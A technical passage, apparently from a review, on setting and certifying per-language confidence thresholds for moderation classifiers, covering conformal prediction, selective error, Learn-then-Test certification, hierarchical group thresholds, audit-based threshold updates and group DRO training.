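| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |

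With separate thresholds, set coverage was between 89% and 91% in every language. For Somali, the share of articles deferred rose from 9.5% under the pooled threshold to 42.9%, and the accuracy of the automatic labels rose from 79.5% to 94.4%. The share of all Somali articles that received a wrong automatic label fell from about 19%, nearly twice the 10% the method was supposed to allow, to about 3%.

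Separate thresholds can raise or lower the total amount of review. Deferral rose from 6.6% to 10.1% on news but fell slightly on tweets, from 59.4% to 58.4%. The pooled threshold had been stricter than necessary for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba tweets, whose set coverage was about 93%, and too loose for seven other languages. Fitting separate thresholds mostly moved review from those three languages to the other seven.

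Even with separate thresholds, the system deferred about 85% of tweets in Amharic and Xitsonga for review, but 35% in Igbo. It deferred more often in languages where the model was less accurate. The rank correlation between accuracy and deferral rate was −0.97 on tweets and −0.70 on news. Vangala and Navya recommend treating a high deferral rate as a reason to collect training data, not to lower the standard.

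The starkest results came from Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages with no tweets in the training data. Under the pooled threshold, the system labelled 9% of Oromo tweets and 17% of Tigrinya tweets without deferring, and only 34% and 38% of those labels were correct, about the same as guessing among three labels. Set coverage was much higher, at roughly 80%, because most sets held several labels. Once each language had its own threshold, the system deferred at least 95% of the tweets in both. When a classifier does little better than guessing in a language, conformal prediction with a separate threshold therefore leads to almost the same policy as deferring everything, but it requires labelled examples to set the threshold.

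The guarantee also fails if the calibration examples differ from the messages the system later receives. When Vangala and Navya fitted thresholds on the tweet dataset's official development data and tested them on its official test data, set coverage fell to 80% in Moroccan Arabic and 85% in Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin, even with a separate threshold for each language. Random splits of the same tweets gave 90% in all three. Moderation is likely to have this problem, because people change their wording to get past filters and the topics of abuse change with the news. An operator should draw the calibration examples from recent traffic in each language and replace them regularly.

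### Why automatic decisions can be wrong more than 10% of the time

A classifier that meets a 90% set coverage target can still get more than 10% of its automatic decisions wrong. Suppose a harmful/harmless classifier has exactly 90% set coverage on 1,000 messages, and 500 of the sets hold both labels. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all 100 failures are among the 500 single-label sets, and the classifier is wrong on 20% of the messages it decides.

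With two labels and no empty sets, the general relation is

selective error = (1 − set coverage) ÷ automated share.

If a classifier has 90% set coverage in two languages but decides 80% of messages in one and 40% in the other, its selective error is 12.5% in the first and 25% in the second. Equal set coverage then leaves speakers of the second language with more deferrals and less reliable decisions. Vangala and Navya at first describe their method as limiting the share of automatic labels that are wrong, but they formally guarantee only that at most 10% of all messages get a wrong automatic label. The sender of an automatically blocked message may care more about the share of automatic labels that are wrong, which is 25% in the second language.

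When there are more than two labels, a set with several labels can also miss the true one, so the single-label decisions may be more accurate than this relation implies, as they were for Somali news. This doesn't always happen. Yao and colleagues applied the same method to gpt-6-luna's judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. In Urdu, 24% of the single-label decisions were wrong on average, although the method met its 90% target for set coverage. An operator who wants to cap selective error has to control it directly, which usually takes more labelled examples.

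Like selective error, set coverage can hide misses when harmful messages are rare. To prevent this, the operator can calibrate on harmful and harmless examples separately, giving each label its own threshold q̂. A live system can apply these thresholds without a message's true label, because it compares the score for "harmful" with the threshold from harmful examples and the score for "harmless" with the threshold from harmless ones.

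This version limits the error rates that matter most in moderation. Suppose an operator has 99 harmful messages in Swahili and wants the set to include "harmful" for at least 95% of such messages. If the 95th smallest score is 0.92, the set includes "harmful" whenever its probability is at least 0.08. The system can automatically allow a message only if that probability is below 0.08, so on average it allows at most 5% of harmful Swahili messages. A second threshold, fitted on harmless Swahili messages, limits automatic false positives in the same way. The English hate-speech pipeline that sent most Tamil posts to review used two cut-offs of this form, with similar targets.

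*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) builds on the same idea. It adapts equal opportunity, a standard that compares groups only on cases with a given true label, so that for each label of interest, the prediction sets include the true label at similar rates across groups. For a safety classifier, this would set the same limit on automatically allowed abuse in every language. Each language would then need enough harmful examples of its own, which may be hard to collect because harmful messages are rare.

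### Equal set coverage can widen the gap in automation

Yao and colleagues tested how separate conformal thresholds affect the share of requests a model can handle by itself. They used gpt-6-luna's answers to 150 of the digital-assistant requests in 51 languages and averaged the results over 200 random splits. With a pooled threshold, set coverage was below 90% in 16 languages. With separate thresholds, it was at least 91% in every language, but English's lead over the lowest language in the share of single-label sets grew from 30 to 51 percentage points.

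| Language | Pooled threshold: set coverage / single-label sets | Separate thresholds: set coverage / single-label sets | Automated share at 0.9 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% / 53% | 91% / 56% | 60% |
| Welsh | 89% / 33% | 93% / 18% | 37% |
| Khmer | 84% / 30% | 94% / 8% | 32% |
| Swahili | 87% / 27% | 95% / 7% | 30% |
| Javanese | 86% / 22% | 96% / 5% | 24% |

With separate thresholds, the system would defer 61% of Swahili requests and 28% of English requests even though the model's top answer was right. With an ordinary confidence threshold of 0.9, those figures would be 39% for Swahili and 23% for English.

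Rounding causes part of the widening. The interface returns probabilities to two decimal places, and in one split, 42 of the 51 separate thresholds were low enough to include every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. At those thresholds, a request got a single label only if the other 58 intents all rounded to zero. Rounding also explains why set coverage exceeded its target in languages such as Javanese.

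Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a different score, which adds up the probabilities of the labels from the most likely down to the true one. English's lead still grew, but only from 30 to 35 points. On the sentence-pair task, the lead grew from 27 to 41 points with this score and from 25 to 47 with the original one. Separate thresholds therefore widened the gap under both scores, but the jump from 30 to 51 overstates the effect for a system that reports exact probabilities. The evidence comes from one model and a small sample. A guard with two labels may also behave differently from a classifier with 59.

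Changing the score did not remove the need for separate thresholds. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend scores of the second kind because the simple score tends to give hard subgroups too little coverage and easy ones too much. But in this test, the pooled threshold gave too little coverage in 24 of the 51 languages with the second score, compared with 16 with the simple one.

### Why equal coverage and equal set size conflict

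Gao and colleagues prove that the conflict between set coverage and automation extends beyond one model. They compare equalized coverage with another fairness standard, equalized set size, which requires the same average number of labels per set in every group. For a classifier with two labels and no empty sets, average set size is 1 plus the share of messages deferred, so equalizing set size means automating the same share of messages in every group.

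Suppose English reaches 90% set coverage at a threshold of q(E) and Swahili needs a looser one, q(S). Suppose also that, at English's threshold, Swahili sets are already larger on average by some amount c. Loosening the threshold can only add labels, so

Swahili set size at q(S) ≥ Swahili set size at q(E) ≥ English set size at q(E) + c.

Equal set coverage therefore leaves Swahili with larger sets. Equalizing set sizes instead would make coverage unequal. If English has an average set size of 1.2 at 90% coverage and Swahili has 1.6, an operator could aim for 1.4 in both, which means deferring 40% of messages in each language. This requires a looser threshold for English, which raises its coverage above 90%, and a stricter one for Swahili, which lowers its coverage below 90%. If each change of 0.1 in set size moves coverage by at least one point, coverage in the two languages ends up at least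 four points apart.

The size of the conflict depends on how different the groups are. Gao and colleagues measured it on three tasks outside safety, with a 90% target. The figures are root-mean-square averages over the groups.

| Task and groups | Distance from target coverage, shared threshold | Change in set size after equalizing coverage | Change in coverage after equalizing set size |
|---|---|---|---|
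| Professions from biographies; men and women | 0.15 points | 0.005 labels | 0.17 points |
| Sentence pairs; ten genres | 1.5 points | 0.05 labels | 2.1 points |
| Photographs of people; four age groups | 0.8 points | 0.17 labels | 2.0 points |

The choice of standard hardly matters for men's and women's biographies, but it matters much more for languages, since Somali news was 12.5 points below the target under the pooled threshold.

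Two studies of decision-making support equal set sizes. In the experiments in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), people used the sets to help them classify, and equalizing coverage made outcomes less fair. The proposed explanation is that harder groups need larger sets to reach the coverage target, and larger sets are less useful to the person deciding. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, used a language model to approximate human decisions and found that equal set sizes, not equal coverage, were associated with fairer outcomes.

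These results only partly apply to moderation. A reviewer who receives a set with both labels learns only that the classifier was unsure, so the fairness of the outcome depends on the quality and speed of the review. If reviewers are accurate and quick in every language, unequal deferral does little harm and equal set coverage is a reasonable aim. If nobody reviews deferred Swahili messages and the system blocks them by default, raising set coverage for Swahili can block more harmless messages.

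### Groups within groups

A threshold for each language can still fail some of its speakers. Suppose five in six Hindi messages are in Devanagari and the rest are in Latin letters. If set coverage is 93% for Devanagari and 75% for Latin letters, Hindi as a whole still has 90%. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies gaps of this kind, such as differences between men and women within an occupation when both have the same coverage overall. Its method raises the scores of whichever group has higher coverage in an occupation and lowers the other group's scores. This shifts coverage towards the people who had too little, while men and women each keep their overall guarantee.

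The operator could instead fit a threshold for every combination of language, script and dialect, but this would soon leave few examples in each. *Bridging Fairness and Efficiency in Conformal Inference* notes that groups with few examples often get excessively wide prediction sets, so a safety classifier would defer more often for them.

Setting a threshold for each group is harder when groups are defined by the identities a comment mentions, because one comment can mention several. Eight identities give 256 possible combinations of mentions, or 512 after separating toxic from harmless comments. An older solution gives each comment the most cautious threshold of any group it belongs to, which protects every group but defers more comments than necessary.

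In *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) instead give each group G an adjustment β(G). The threshold for a message x with candidate label y is the sum of the adjustments for all the groups that contain the pair (x, y). If the adjustment is 0.60 for all messages, 0.10 for those that mention Muslims and 0.05 for those that mention women, a message that mentions Muslim women gets a threshold of 0.75.

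The method chooses the adjustments to minimize a penalty on the calibration examples. If an example has score s and threshold θ, the penalty is

(1 − α)(s − θ) if s ≥ θ, and α(θ − s) if s < θ.

Raising the threshold θ slightly reduces the penalty at a rate of (1 − α) for each score above it and increases the penalty at a rate of α for each score below it. These effects balance when a share α of the scores (10% for a 90% target) lies above the threshold. Because each group has its own adjustment, the balance has to hold within each group, even when the groups overlap. It doesn't have to hold for comments that mention both Muslims and women unless the operator also lists those comments as a group. When the groups don't overlap, the method gives essentially the same thresholds as Mondrian conformal prediction.

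The guarantee is approximate and weaker for rare groups. The bound on a group's coverage error shrinks with the square root of the total number of calibration examples and is inversely proportional to the group's share of them, so it is ten times looser for a group that makes up 1% of the examples than for one that makes up 10%.

Bairaktari and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments 100 times, using a fine-tuned DistilBERT classifier and 16 overlapping groups formed from eight identities and the two labels, toxic and non-toxic. The system had no access to which identities a comment mentioned, so it estimated the probability of each from the classifier's output and the candidate label. This shows that the method can work when group membership is uncertain. The test does not address whether an operator may legally infer such attributes about users.

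When groups averaged more than about 500 calibration examples, Kandinsky conformal prediction came closest to the target coverage, averaged over the groups. When they averaged 250, calibrating toxic and non-toxic comments separately did better, but that method did not improve with more data. When they averaged 4,000, Kandinsky was the best method for groups with more than 2,000 examples. This is the most direct evidence on moderation, and it includes groups such as toxic comments that mention a religion, where abstaining more had brought little benefit. But the test measured the coverage and size of the prediction sets, not the error rate of automatic decisions.

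### Guaranteeing that no group has too many deferrals

Conformal prediction puts no limit on deferral. A classifier that returned both labels for every message would meet any coverage target. In *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, Casacuberta and Kanade construct classifiers that limit both errors and abstention, even for overlapping groups.

They start from a predictor h that gives each message a probability h(x) of being harmful. The predictor must be calibrated overall and also multiaccurate, meaning that its average prediction nearly matches the true rate of harm in every group on a list. If y is 1 for harmful messages and 0 for harmless ones, and g(x) is 1 for members of group g and 0 for everyone else, multiaccuracy with tolerance δ requires

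|E[g(x) × (y − h(x))]| ≤ δ for every group g.

The classifier treats a message as harmless if h(x) is at most ε and as harmful if h(x) is at least 1 − ε, and it abstains in between. Casacuberta and Kanade prove that it decides wrongly on at most about a fraction ε of all messages. They also prove that, in every group, it abstains on only slightly more messages than the best classifier that never errs when it decides, chosen from a reference class.

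To see why, suppose a reference classifier can pick out some messages in a group that are all harmful. If h is multiaccurate on those messages too, its average prediction for them must be close to 1. Nearly all of them then score above 1 − ε, so the new classifier also decides them. The same reasoning applies to messages that are all harmless.

If abstaining counts as returning both labels, this rule also guarantees each group set coverage of at least 1 − ε ÷ (the group's share of messages). For ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 90% for a group with 10% of messages, but 0% for a group with 1%. Mondrian conformal prediction therefore protects small language communities better, because it gives every group the same coverage guarantee whatever its share of messages.

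The proof also requires multiaccuracy to within ε²/8, or about 0.00001 when ε is 0.01, which no realistic set of labelled messages could confirm. If no reference classifier can decide a language's messages without error, the system can defer all of them without exceeding the limit on abstention. Casacuberta and Kanade tested their methods only on synthetic data.

Their work also gives a reason to keep one threshold for everyone. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, deferring a harmful message has a loss of 0.3 and deferring a harmless one has a loss of 0.1. If a message has a probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is p for allowing it, 1 − p for flagging it and 0.1 + 0.2p for deferring it. Deferring has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.125 and 0.75, whatever group the message comes from. If the scores are accurate within every group, the best cut-offs differ between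 groups only when the losses do, for instance because reviews take longer in one language. But an operator needs labelled messages in a language both to check that the scores are accurate there and to set a separate threshold for it.

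## How many labelled examples a group threshold needs

To certify with 90% confidence that a classifier's selective error in a language is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 45 labelled messages that the classifier decided automatically. Forty-five is enough only if the classifier got all of them right. Stricter targets and rare kinds of harm require far more. Most of the experiments below use intent detection or multiple-choice science questions. One includes moderation, but only in English.

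### Certifying an error rate

A low error rate in a small sample proves little. A classifier that gets 10% of its automatic decisions wrong has about a 12% chance of making no errors in a sample of 20 such decisions.

To certify a target α, the operator calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly α. For n automatic decisions with e errors, this probability is

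p = Σ C(n, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(n − k), summed over k from 0 to e,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k decisions out of n. The operator certifies the target if p is at most δ, the tolerated chance of a false certificate, which is 0.10 for 90% confidence. With no errors, p is simply (1 − α)^n, so the sample must satisfy

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α).

With no errors, this gives 22 decisions for a 10% target, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. Each error raises the number. For a 5% target, it rises to 77 with one error, 105 with two and 132 with three.

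The classifier's true selective error also has to be well below the target. If it is 3%, the classifier has only a 25% chance of making no errors in 45 decisions, so the operator should plan for a larger sample.

These figures count only automatic decisions, not deferred messages. Based on how often gpt-6-luna automated intent-detection requests, collecting 45 automatic decisions would take about 76 labelled requests in English, 125 in Swahili and 167 in Javanese. The languages in which a classifier is least confident need the most labelled examples, and such examples are often scarce in those languages.

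### Choosing among several thresholds

The calculation so far assumes that the operator picked the threshold before looking at the labels. An operator who tries 50 thresholds and keeps one that passes has had 50 chances to find one that passes by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a multiple-testing problem. For each candidate threshold, the operator tries to reject the hypothesis that its selective error is above the target.

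They offer two main ways to keep the overall chance of a false certificate at δ. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With δ = 0.10 and 50 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.10 ÷ 50 = 0.002, which raises the minimum for a 5% target from 45 error-free decisions to 122.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem by testing each threshold at the full δ. The operator tests the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The operator must choose the order without looking at the labels.

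Fixed-sequence testing is weakest at its first step. The strictest threshold automates the fewest messages, so it may fail for lack of examples and end the test before it reaches a looser threshold that would have passed. *ThinkJev* (2026), a study of language models making multiple-choice decisions, points out that the test also accepts no threshold if the most confident answers already contain errors. One of its models, Qwen3.5-9B, passed the test for a 10% error target but not for any stricter one.

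### Why rare harm takes thousands of labels

When harmful messages are rare, the operator has to certify the miss rate instead of selective error, and only harmful messages count towards the sample. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% takes 230 harmful messages, none of which the classifier allowed automatically. If 1% of messages in a language are harmful, the operator has to label about 23,000 random messages to find 230. At the 0.29% that Tonneau and colleagues measured for hateful tweets, the number rises to about 79,000. At that rate, their 540,000 labelled tweets would contain about 1,570 hateful ones, enough to certify the miss rate in six languages.

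A looser target is more realistic. Certifying a miss rate of 10% takes 22 harmful messages, which means labelling about 2,200 random messages if 1% are harmful. The operator can't draw the harmful messages from those the classifier has already flagged, because that sample leaves out every miss. User reports are also biased, because people report some kinds of abuse more than others.

The choice of error rate matters as much as the number of labels. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) certify a different rate, the share of allowed messages that are harmful. In their datasets, 44% to 67% of the test examples were harmful or otherwise in the class the system must not miss. If only 1% of messages were harmful, a system that allowed every message would meet a 5% target for this rate.

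They tested nine classifiers, including a small guard model and several commercial decision models, on six English datasets, though not every classifier on every dataset. Two covered moderation, two covered attacks on AI systems and unsafe behaviour by AI agents, and two covered document search. For each of 47 combinations of classifier and dataset, they set thresholds for six targets between 5% and 50%, in three ways:

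| How they set the threshold | Share of measurable cases in which the test error exceeded the target |
|---|---|
| Treat the scores as accurate probabilities | 42.0% |
| Choose a threshold that met the target on labelled examples | 51.7% |
| Certify with Learn-then-Test | 7.8% |

Certification was much safer but often unavailable. At the 5% target, it produced a threshold in only 10 of the 47 combinations. On Aegis, a moderation dataset with 579 labelled prompts for choosing thresholds, it produced none. On WildGuardMix, which had 849, the small Qwen3Guard got a certified threshold but allowed only 43% of harmless prompts. When certification produced no threshold, the system blocked every message.

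### What 83 to 500 labels per language achieve

Yao and colleagues tested how often an operator could certify a selective error of 5% with a given number of labels per language. The task was intent detection in 51 languages. They used fixed-sequence testing on thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.50 and repeated the experiment on 200 random splits of the requests. They also fitted an uncertified threshold, the lowest one with an error of at most 5% on the same labelled requests.

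| Labels per language | Certified: gpt-6-luna / Microsoft / Perplexity | Uncertified threshold missed the target: gpt-6-luna / Microsoft / Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% / 0.2% / 4% | 61.6% / 57.7% / 54.4% |
| 150 | 2% / 30% / 27% | 59.1% / 56.3% / 53.1% |
| 300 | 11% / 63% / 55% | 51.4% / 52.5% / 50.2% |
| 500 | 18% / 87% / 78% | 48.9% / 52.7% / 51.2% |

With 83 labels, certification almost never succeeded. In an earlier test with gpt-6-luna, certification failed at the first step in all 51 languages, because it needs at least 45 requests with a confidence of 0.99 or more and no language had more than 26. With 300 labels, certification succeeded in more than half of cases on two of the three interfaces. The Bonferroni correction did much worse, certifying a threshold in at most 23% of cases even with 500 labels.

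When Yao and colleagues started the sequence of thresholds at 1.00 instead of 0.99, certification failed every time on the Microsoft and Perplexity interfaces, which never return a probability of exactly 1. An operator can avoid this by leaving out thresholds with too few automatic decisions to pass, as Messoudi and Mansar did.

The uncertified thresholds missed the target about half the time, regardless of the number of labels. Choosing the lowest threshold with an observed error of at most 5% puts the true error close to 5%, but it can fall on either side by chance. More labels mainly reduce how far the error exceeds the target. In the earlier gpt-6-luna test, the error was above 10% in five languages with 25 labels and in one language with 50.

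The gap between languages remained after certification. With 500 labels, Perplexity's model got a certified threshold in every split for English but in only 12% of splits for Khmer. If the operator deferred every request in a language with no certified threshold, the model would automate 78% of English requests and an average of 46% in the other languages.

Certifying many languages also raises the chance of a false certificate. An operator who certifies 50 languages separately, each with 90% confidence, could issue as many as five false certificates on average. Limiting the chance of issuing any to 10% requires the Bonferroni correction again, this time across languages, so each language needs 122 error-free decisions for a 5% target.

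### Falling back on a larger group

Many dialects and small languages will not have enough labels for a certificate of their own. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, propose arranging groups in a tree, so that a small group can use the threshold of a larger one that contains it. A moderation system might place Hindi in Latin letters under Hindi, and Hindi under all languages. The method works as follows:

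1. Divide the tolerated chance of a false certificate by the number of groups in the tree. With a total of 5% and five groups, each gets 1%.
2. Start with the smallest groups. For each, find the loosest threshold at which the upper confidence limit on selective error is within the target. Leave the group without a threshold if none qualifies.
3. Remove the labelled examples that these thresholds would decide, and fit the parent group's threshold on the rest. Continue up to the top of the tree.
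4. For a new message, try the threshold of its smallest group first. If that group has no threshold, or the message does not pass it, try the parent, and so on. Abstain if the message passes none of them.

The third step matters because the parent's threshold applies only to messages that the smaller groups' thresholds left undecided, which tend to be harder. A threshold fitted on all the parent's messages would be too loose for these harder ones.

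Salem and colleagues tested the method on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions in English, grouped by difficulty rather than language. They aimed for a selective error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence, and repeated the test on 500 random splits. Compared with a single global threshold, the method reduced the automated share from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The overall error rate never exceeded 10% for either model with the method, but with the global threshold it did in 11% of splits for Qwen3-4B and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

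Even those global rates exceed the promised 5%. Chance variation in the test questions may explain part of the excess. The selection procedure probably contributes too, because it picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100 candidates without the safeguards that Learn-then-Test uses against thresholds that pass by chance. The hierarchical method selects thresholds the same way, so an operator who needs a firm guarantee should add fixed-sequence testing within each group.

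A global threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. Salem and colleagues fitted thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. The global threshold then exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, while separate thresholds for each difficulty level never exceeded it. The difficulty levels were partly circular because they came from the model's own confidence. When the levels were based on another model's confidence, the global threshold exceeded the target in 31% and 36% of trials, and separate thresholds did so in 2%.

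The same could happen on a platform whose mix of languages changes. Suppose that, at a shared threshold, selective error is 3% in English and 15% in Swahili. If Swahili accounts for 10% of automatic decisions and English for the rest, the overall error is 4.2%, which meets a 5% target. If Swahili's share grows to 30%, the overall error rises to 6.6%, even though the error rate in each language is the same as before.

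Much of the hierarchical method's advantage came from deferring more cases. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until it automated the same share of cases as the hierarchy, it protected the worst difficulty group about equally well in five of six comparisons. But they had to run the hierarchy first to know what share to match, so the hierarchy's practical value is in finding how cautious the system needs to be.

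### When a small group differs from its parent

Borrowing a parent group's threshold is safe only if a given confidence score corresponds to the same error rate in both groups. The parent's certificate covers the average error over all the messages its threshold decides. With 30 errors in 1,000 labelled decisions, or 3%, the parent easily passes a 5% target. But if 50 of those decisions come from a small group and contain 10 of the errors, that group has a selective error of 20%.

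This happened with the science questions. Under the global threshold, and without any change in the mix, at least one difficulty group exceeded the 10% error target in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix of questions. When Salem and colleagues required at least 200 labelled examples for a group to have its own threshold, all three difficulty groups fell back on the larger group's threshold, and the overall error rate again exceeded the target in 5.4% of trials.

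The guarantee may not hold even for a group with its own certified threshold, because the method passes any message that fails this threshold to the parent, which can accept it if the parent's threshold is looser. An operator who wants the guarantee to hold for the group should pass messages to the parent only when the group has no certified threshold.

Borrowing a threshold from another language can be worse than fitting one on a small sample. In Yao and colleagues' data, a threshold fitted on 75 English requests and applied to other languages missed the 5% target in 69% of cases, compared with 47% for a threshold fitted on 75 requests in the language itself. The result depends heavily on the sample. In one split, the English requests happened to produce a strict threshold of 0.74, which missed the target in only 12 of the 51 languages.

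A borrowed threshold can also be too strict. When Salem and colleagues applied a threshold fitted on a harder set of exam questions to the science questions, it let Llama answer 29% of them. A threshold fitted on 100 labelled science questions let it answer 56%, and one fitted on 500 let it answer 70%. With 25 labelled questions, Llama could answer none, because a sample that small cannot certify a threshold even if it contains no errors.

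The operator can rarely check in advance whether a small group resembles its parent, because the check needs labels the group lacks. Twenty error-free decisions rule out a selective error above about 11% with 90% confidence, but they can't distinguish 2% from 8%. It is therefore best to treat the parent's threshold as a temporary measure for groups with few labels, and to add extra human review until they have enough.

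### Keeping a threshold valid

A certificate, like a conformal guarantee, no longer holds when the messages change. Updating the classifier can also invalidate it, and a laxer threshold in one language gives abusers a reason to switch to that language.

Even a change to a model's instructions can greatly alter its error rate at a given threshold. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason before answering, the error rate at its old threshold was 20%, twice the target. A new threshold reduced the error rate to 7%, but also cut the share of questions handled automatically from 67% to 36%. For Llama and Gemma, the same change lowered the error rate, so the old thresholds deferred more questions than necessary. An operator can't tell whether a change will raise or lower the error rate without new labels.

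Routine review does not supply the labelled examples a group threshold needs. If reviewers see only deferred messages, they never label the ones the classifier decided on its own, and the operator needs those labels to measure its error rate. Suppose a harmless Swahili word becomes an insult, and the classifier keeps allowing posts that use it with a confidence of 0.97. Reviewers never see those posts, so their labels don't reveal the problem. Appeals reveal some false positives but not missed abuse, because people whose abusive posts were allowed have no reason to appeal.

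The operator therefore has to send a random sample of automatic decisions in each language to reviewers, who should not see what the classifier decided. With a monthly sample of 100 per language, finding nine or more errors can serve as a rough alarm. The chance of this happening in a given month is 6% if selective error is 5%, and 68% if it has doubled to 10%. The operator would probably detect a doubling within two months, but would often miss a smaller increase.

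Estimating how many harmful messages the classifier misses requires a different sample, because so few allowed messages are harmful. If 1% of messages are harmful and the classifier allows a tenth of those, only about one allowed message in 1,000 is harmful. The operator can sample suspicious allowed messages more heavily and correct for this by counting each miss found as 1 ÷ q misses, where q is that message's chance of being sampled.

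For example, reviewers might check 10% of allowed messages with a harm score above 0.02 and 0.1% of the rest. If they find 12 misses in the first set and one in the second, the estimate is 120 + 1,000 = 1,120 misses. The single miss in the second set accounts for most of that total, so the estimate is very uncertain. The operator should check more of the low-scoring messages before relying on the estimate.

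Audits can also adjust the threshold continuously. After each audited automatic decision, the operator updates the language's threshold τ by

τ(t + 1) = τ(t) + η × (e(t) − α),

where e(t) is 1 if decision t was wrong and 0 if it was right, α is the target error and η sets the step size. Statisticians use similar updates to keep conformal prediction on target as data change. With a target of 5% and η = 0.01, each error raises the threshold by 0.0095 and each correct decision lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold stays level when one decision in 20 is wrong.

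Adding up the updates shows what this achieves. After T audited decisions,

average error − α = (τ(T + 1) − τ(1)) ÷ (η × T).

If the threshold starts at 0.90, it can't rise above about 1.01, because the classifier stops deciding anything once the threshold passes 1. After T audits, the average error can therefore exceed the target by at most about 11 ÷ T, which is 11 percentage points after 100 audits and 1.1 points after 1,000. This limit holds however the messages change, but it applies only to the average over the whole period, so the error rate could be far above 5% during a bad week.

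If the threshold passes 1, the classifier makes no more automatic decisions to audit, and the updates stop. Reviewers then have to label some deferred messages and compare their labels with what the classifier would have decided. The method is also slow where labels are scarce. A language with 20 audits a week would need 50 weeks to reach 1,000 audits. With a larger step size, the threshold adapts faster but jumps after every error. At η = 0.05, two errors in a row would move it from 0.90 to 0.995, and the classifier would defer nearly every message in that language until enough correct decisions had lowered the threshold.

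## Narrowing the gap without separate thresholds

An operator can keep one threshold for everyone and change the classifier or its input so that the threshold works more evenly across languages and groups. The main options are to train for equal accuracy across groups, to translate messages into English before classifying them, and to train on many languages. Evidence on training for equal accuracy includes work on toxicity detection in English, evidence on translation comes mostly from intent detection, and evidence on multilingual training comes from guard models.

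### Training on the worst-off group

Standard training minimizes the average loss over all training examples, where loss measures how wrong the classifier is. A small group hardly affects that average. Suppose one group has 99% of the comments and a loss of 0.2, and another has 1% of the comments and a loss of 0.9. Halving the small group's loss would lower the average only from 0.207 to 0.2025.

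Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

loss to minimize = the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in g.

In the example, training would concentrate on the group at 0.9. The method needs a group label for every training example, but the finished classifier works without group labels.

Jones and colleagues used group DRO to train classifiers on the five datasets where abstention had failed the worst group. The groups' accuracies became much more similar, and abstaining more then raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. This accuracy rose about as fast as it would under abstention that ignores groups, though it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The groups' margins also became more alike, although group DRO does not directly optimize for this.

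The few exceptions seem to come from bad labels. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell in two groups once the classifier was deciding less than 1% of their examples. Of the 20 examples in those groups that the classifier was most confident about, 17 had the wrong label. On CivilComments, two groups improved only slowly, but they followed the general pattern after the researchers removed comments that only 50% to 60% of annotators had called toxic.

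Surana got the opposite result with comments from the same collection. After training with group DRO, the classifier's overall error rate rose as it abstained more. Surana also tried a simpler method, reweighting, which weights each comment in inverse proportion to the size of its group.

| | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of toxicity scores | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
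| Calibration error | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Extra errors on comments mentioning white people | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Extra errors on comments mentioning Muslims | 9.3 points | 6.9 points | 7.0 points |
| Harmless comments mentioning white people that scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| Overall error as abstention increases | Falls steeply | Falls less steeply | Rises |

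Both methods made the classifier confidently wrong about more harmless comments. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the system would automatically flag about one in ten harmless comments that mention white people, compared with one in 200 after standard training.

### Why group DRO worked in one study and failed in the other

Surana blames the high calibration error for the failure of abstention. But poor calibration can't cause this by itself, because rescaling confidence doesn't change which decisions rank highest. Group DRO must also have changed the ranking.

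A shift in the scores could have reduced the benefit of abstaining. Group DRO raised the toxicity scores of most harmless comments that mention an identity, and Surana's classifier measures confidence by how far a score is from 0.5. If the scores shifted so far that 0.8 became the best dividing line between harmless and toxic, the classifier would wrongly call a harmless comment scoring 0.75 toxic with 75% confidence, and rightly call one scoring 0.35 harmless with 65% confidence. Raising the confidence threshold would then defer the correct decision before the wrong one. The toxicity scores still separated toxic from harmless comments well, with an AUROC of 0.928, which fits this explanation. If it is right, moving the dividing line might restore much of the benefit, but Surana didn't test this.

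Jones and colleagues expected abstention to help because group DRO had made the groups similarly accurate. In Surana's experiment, the excess error on comments mentioning white people stayed at about 20 points even with group DRO. The result is therefore weak evidence against their argument, but it shows that group DRO can fail to equalize accuracy.

The way Surana's training handled rare groups probably contributed. After each batch of comments, it updated each group's weight q(g) by

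q(g) ← q(g) × exp(η × L(g)),

where L(g) is the group's loss in that batch and η is the step size. A group with no comments in the batch has no loss to raise its weight. In Surana's standard training, which used batches of 16 and went through the data twice, comments mentioning no identity would appear in practically all of the 20,000 batches. Comments mentioning Jewish people would appear in only about 1,300. If group DRO used the same settings, the largest group had by far the most chances to gain weight. Comments mentioning no identity ended up with 83% of the weight, although the method is meant to favour whichever group is worst off. Surana suggests sampling the rare groups more often.

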